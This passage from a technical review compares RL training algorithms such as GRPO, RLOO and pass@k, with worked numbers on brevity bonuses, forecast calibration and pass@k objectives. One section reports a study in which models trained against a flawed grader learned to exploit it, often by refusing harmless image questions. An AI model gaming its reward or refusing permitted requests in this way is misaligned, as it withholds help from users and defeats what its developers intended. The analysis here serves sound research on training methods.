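| C, 1 pass | 28% | 23% | 21% | 23% |
| D, no passes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 2% |

RLOO and division by the whole batch's spread give the same shares as mean-only GRPO, because each multiplies all four groups' advantages by a single constant.

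Without the bonus, D has no effect on the model under any of these rules. With the bonus, D trains the model to fail in fewer tokens, and the strength of this effect depends on the algorithm. The advantage of the 100-token failure on D is 58% of the advantage of the only working program on C under GRPO, and 4% under mean-only GRPO.

Splitting the push by component shows the same pattern across the whole batch. Brevity accounts for 31% of the push under GRPO, most of it from D, and 8% under mean-only GRPO. Cutting the bonus to a tenth lowers brevity's share to 28% under GRPO and to less than 1% under mean-only GRPO. Keeping the original bonus but filtering out groups with no passes lowers GRPO's share to about 6%. A developer who sees these numbers before training can choose the filter or drop the division instead of wasting a run on tuning the bonus.

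The shares are based on the assumption that the gradient difference between favoured and disfavoured answers has the same length on every prompt. Anyone with access to the training code can check this by computing each prompt's gradient separately, which takes one backward pass per prompt. The test also describes only the first update. The shares change as pass rates change, and a bias that is absent at the start can appear later, so the test is worth repeating on a few checkpoints.

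### Forecasting uncertain outcomes

The push shares measure how division changes the weight of each prompt. On tasks with random outcomes, division can also change which answer the model learns to give to a single prompt. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability that an event would happen. The grader scored each forecast against one observed outcome, giving the logarithm of the stated probability if the event happened and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it didn't. A model earns the highest average score by stating the true probability.

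The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own hidden probability. The model was a table of adjustable weights that chose one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. The outcomes came from a large laboratory screen, and the test used genes whose suppression was not in the training data.

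The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. AUROC is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that did not.

| Algorithm | Artificial data, calibration error | Artificial data, AUROC | Gene data, calibration error | Gene data, AUROC | Gene data, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
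| Mean-only GRPO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO drove forecasts to 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and to 1% for all the others. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast is on. It was practically the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

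A group of two rollouts is enough to show the cause. Suppose the event has a true probability of 70%, and one rollout forecasts 70% while the other forecasts 80%. The table shows the advantage of the 80% forecast.

| Outcome | How often | Mean-only advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | +0.067 | +1 |
| It does not happen | 30% | −0.203 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.014 | +0.40 |

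The logarithmic score gives the overconfident forecast a small gain when the event happens and a loss three times as large when it does not. Over many groups the losses outweigh the gains, so mean-only GRPO pushes the forecast down. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss equal in size. The overconfident forecast wins 70% of the comparisons, so GRPO with this division pushes it up.

Larger groups have the same problem once the forecasts lie close together. Let $q$ be their mean and $s$ their spread. Over a narrow range the score is nearly a straight line, and division removes the slope of a straight line. A forecast $f$ therefore has an advantage of about $(f-q)/s$ if the event happens and $-(f-q)/s$ if it does not. With a true probability $p$, the average is

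$$(2p-1)\,\frac{f-q}{s}$$

If $p$ is above one half, this favours the higher forecasts in every group, whatever the group's mean, so forecasts can rise past $p$. If $p$ is below one half, they fall in the same way.

Dividing by the spread of a group's scores can change the expected direction of the update on a single prompt here, because the same question may produce some groups in which the event happened and others in which it did not. These two kinds of group have different spreads, so division changes their relative weights. In an ordinary pass-or-fail task, division cannot change the expected direction of the update on a single prompt.

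The straight-line argument applies to any smooth score that rewards accurate probabilities, not just the logarithmic score. This includes the squared errors used to train judges of generated images. Bereket and Leskovec calculated GRPO's advantages for squared errors and found that these also favour overconfident forecasts.

Removing the division reduced the calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002 on the artificial data and from 0.292 to 0.036 on the gene data. Ratio clipping did not cause the error, since results on the artificial data hardly changed between one and ten updates per batch, or between clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.001. The gene runs used only one language model and one data set, but the theory predicts the direction of the error, and the error was about eight times larger with the division than without it. GRPO would probably have looked better with early stopping, because its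 validation score began to fall early in the run and the researchers evaluated it at the late checkpoint where the other three did best.

The pre-training test could miss this bias. When forecasts are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the scores have the same spread under either outcome, and GRPO's advantages are close to correct. The bias appears as the forecasts converge. For forecasting tasks, a developer should therefore also compute the advantages on artificial groups of forecasts clustered around a known probability.

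### A grader with an obvious flaw

With a badly flawed grader, GRPO came out ahead. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer questions about images, using a grader that ignored both the question and the image:

- 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal;
- 1 point for any other answer that contained "sorry" or "cannot";
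- −1 for everything else;
- half a point off for every five words beyond the first 15.

Training used 500 examples, some harmless and some risky, and ran for two epochs with eight rollouts per group. A much larger model then judged whether each answer exploited the grader, for instance by refusing a harmless request. Refusing a risky request did not count as exploitation.

| Algorithm | Share of answers that exploited the grader |
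|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across the three model sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across the three model sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% with 2 billion parameters, 48.5% with 4 billion, 45.5% with 8 billion |

Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a grader's reliability is uncertain, because its normalisation dilutes extreme scores. In the experiments with length penalties and prediction rewards, however, the same normalisation turned tiny shaping terms into the main influence on the model. These findings are compatible because GRPO divides advantages by the spread of the scores, which shrinks them when the spread is above 1 and enlarges them when it is below 1.

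| Group of eight | Spread | Top advantage, mean-only | Top advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact refusal (5), seven short ordinary answers (−1) | 1.98 | +5.25 | +2.65 |
| One pass, seven failures | 0.33 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| Eight failures with the brevity bonus | 0.023 | +0.035 | +1.53 |

The refusal grader has unusually large score gaps. An ordinary 100-word answer scores −9.5, so the first exact refusal in a group of such answers scores 14.5 points higher. RLOO gives that refusal an advantage of +14.5, and GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, still gives it +2.65. Scores between 0 and 1 never have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with most graders GRPO's division enlarges score differences, including those caused by flaws in the grader.

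The same paper also used an outcome-only grader, which scored whether the model refused or answered and subtracted 0.01 per word. When all eight rollouts on an image behave alike, their scores usually differ because of length. If they run from 40 to 110 words in steps of ten, the shortest has a mean-only advantage of +0.35 and a GRPO advantage of +1.53. This pressure toward shorter responses may have contributed to the short refusals that GRPO learned from that grader.

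Dilution also doesn't fully explain the ranking. DAPO divides by the group's spread, as GRPO does, yet the 2-billion-parameter model exploited the grader as often under DAPO as under RLOO. Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's improvement in larger models to its separate clipping limits, but the settings they list include only one clipping range, 0.2. If the runs used AdamW, the optimiser would have cancelled most of the effect of a uniform difference in the size of the advantages. Larger advantages would still have made the KL penalty relatively weaker, because its coefficient was the same in every run. The RLOO runs also included this penalty in the score, and the GRPO runs did not, so the comparison changed two things at once.

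Among the models with 2 billion parameters, RLOO reached a high score fastest and GRPO slowest. Training stopped after two epochs for every algorithm, so GRPO may have been learning the same behaviour more slowly. Comparing the models at equal training scores would test this. The evidence supports using GRPO to slow the exploitation of a grader with large score gaps, but not as a general defence. Repairing the grader removes the incentive to exploit it altogether.

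### Training for one success in several tries

A developer can also change the algorithm on purpose, to get a different goal out of the same scores. Programmers often sample several solutions and keep one that works. What counts then is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries. For independent tries this is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

$$k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

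The direction for each prompt is the same as in ordinary training, and only the weight changes. With $k=4$, the factor is 2.7 at a pass rate of 1/8, 0.5 at 1/2 and less than 0.01 at 7/8. When the model already solves a prompt most of the time, raising its pass rate further adds almost nothing to the objective.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, turn this into an unbiased estimate. They multiply each rollout's leave-one-out advantage by the chance that $k-1$ rollouts drawn from the rest of the group all fail, because a rollout can decide the result only if the other $k-1$ fail. With $k=4$ and groups of eight, the multiplier is 1 for the lone success on C, 0.11 for a success on B and 0 for a success on A.

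Chen and colleagues start from the scores instead. They form every possible set of $k$ rollouts from the group, give each set the score of its best member, and apply GRPO's formula to the sets. Each rollout then gets the average advantage of the sets it belongs to. A closed formula replaces the enumeration. Let $N_-$ be the number of failures among $G$ rollouts. The share of successful sets is

$$R = 1-\binom{N_-}{k}\Big/\binom{G}{k}$$

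and the advantages are

$$\hat A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{R}} \qquad\qquad \hat A_{\text{fail}}=-\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\,\hat A_{\text{pass}}$$

On C, 35 of the 70 possible sets of four responses contain the success, so $R$ is 0.5. The success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −0.14. The pre-training test shows how the learning signal shifts.

| Rule | A, 7 passes | B, 4 passes | C, 1 pass | D, no passes |
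|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 28% | 43% | 28% | 0% |
| Pass@2 | 0% | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Pass@4 | 0% | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Prompt A no longer produces a learning signal because every set of two or more of its rollouts contains a success. Prompt D still produces none, so training for pass@k does not help with prompts on which every rollout fails. In groups of 32 rollouts, the signal is largest at a pass rate of 25% for pass@8, compared with 50% for standard GRPO.

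Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on logic and number puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in one try and the percentage solved in at least one of $k$ tries.

| Training | 7B, one try | 7B, $k$ tries | 32B, one try | 32B, $k$ tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Standard | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
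| Pass@k, then standard | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

The smaller model gained a lot, while the larger one gained little. Much of the smaller model's gain came from one category, code-breaking puzzles. It solved 1.2% of them after standard training and 96.9% after the two stages, but the larger model reached 95.8% with standard training alone. This suggests that pass@k training helped the smaller model learn a kind of puzzle that the larger one could learn without it. The second stage also adds training, which could account for part of the gain in the last row.

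The pass@k procedure gives some failed answers credit for the success of others in their set, so the researchers tested whether rewarding failures was itself the cause of the improvement. They found that it was not. When they randomly marked 10%, 30% or 50% of failed answers as correct, both measures got worse, and the decline grew with the share of answers mislabelled.

They conclude that pass@k training does not harm single attempts, although their larger model and an internal vision-language model each lost 0.7 points when given one try. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found a clearer trade-off when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on sums of two products. Training with a higher $k$ improved the chance of a success in many tries and lowered it in a few, with smaller gains at each step. Developers who use only the first answer therefore have little reason to finish a run with pass@k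 training, though it may help as an early stage.

One added line of code lets GRPO raise any smooth function $F$ of the pass rate, by multiplying each advantage by $F'(\hat p)\,\sigma$ before clipping. A simple multiplier is the failure rate $1-\hat p$, which in large groups amounts to pass@2 training with spread division. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that the developers of the Kimi 1.5 model got the same effect by drawing prompts more often the more the model failed them.

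### Do all these algorithms end in the same place?

Davis and Recht object to treating such choices as important. For pass-or-fail scores, the plain pass rate, GRPO's arcsine, the logarithm and pass@k all rise with the pass rate, so each is highest at a pass rate of 1. If the model can reach 1 on every prompt, and training finds the best possible parameters, all these objectives lead to a model that always passes.

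They grant that the choice may affect the path training takes, and that its effects are hard to predict when there are many questions. The objection is sound, and several experiments fit it. GRPO and RLOO finished with equal results when both trained on partial credit for tests, and division made no difference to a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. But the objection depends on the model having enough capacity and enough training, and on there being a single pass-or-fail goal.

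When a model's capacity is limited, different algorithms can favour different trade-offs between prompts. Suppose that a small model can pass two prompts 54% of the time each, or pass one 99% of the time and the other 5%, and can do no better. Mean-only GRPO favours the even split because its average pass rate is 54%, against 52% for the uneven one. GRPO follows the arcsine objective in large groups, and this totals 3.30 for the even split and 3.39 for the uneven one, so GRPO favours specialising. Pass@4 strongly favours the even split, with an average of 96% against 59%. More training would not remove this disagreement, because the objectives do not all have the same best model.

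Most training runs also stop long before the optimum. In the one-parameter model, with very large groups and small steps, prompts that start with a lower pass rate take longer to reach 50%. Starting at 1% takes 8.1 times as long as starting at 10% under mean-only GRPO, and 3.7 times as long under GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation. With a fixed training budget, mean-only GRPO therefore leaves the hardest prompts further behind, even though both algorithms would eventually solve them. A prompt that never produces a success stays unsolved under either algorithm. A KL penalty can also hold the pass rate below 1, at a level that depends on whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

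The assumption that fails most often in practice is that the task has a single pass-or-fail goal. The forecasting task has one goal, but its scores can fall between pass and fail, and its outcomes are random. Mean-only GRPO learns to forecast the true probability, while GRPO learns to forecast 1% or 99%, and no amount of capacity or training removes this difference. The two algorithms can diverge in the same way when a score has several components, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes how much each component counts from one group to the next.

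The refusal grader is closer to the case that Davis and Recht describe. One refusal sentence earns the highest possible score on every prompt, so GRPO, RLOO and DAPO all have the same optimum, which is to refuse everything. The differences that Yao and colleagues measured after two epochs should therefore shrink with more training, apart from any effect of the KL penalty. On the gene data, by contrast, more training moved GRPO further from the other algorithms. A practical way to tell whether an algorithm changes only how fast a model learns, or also what it finally learns, is to extend two short runs and see whether the gap between them closes or widens.
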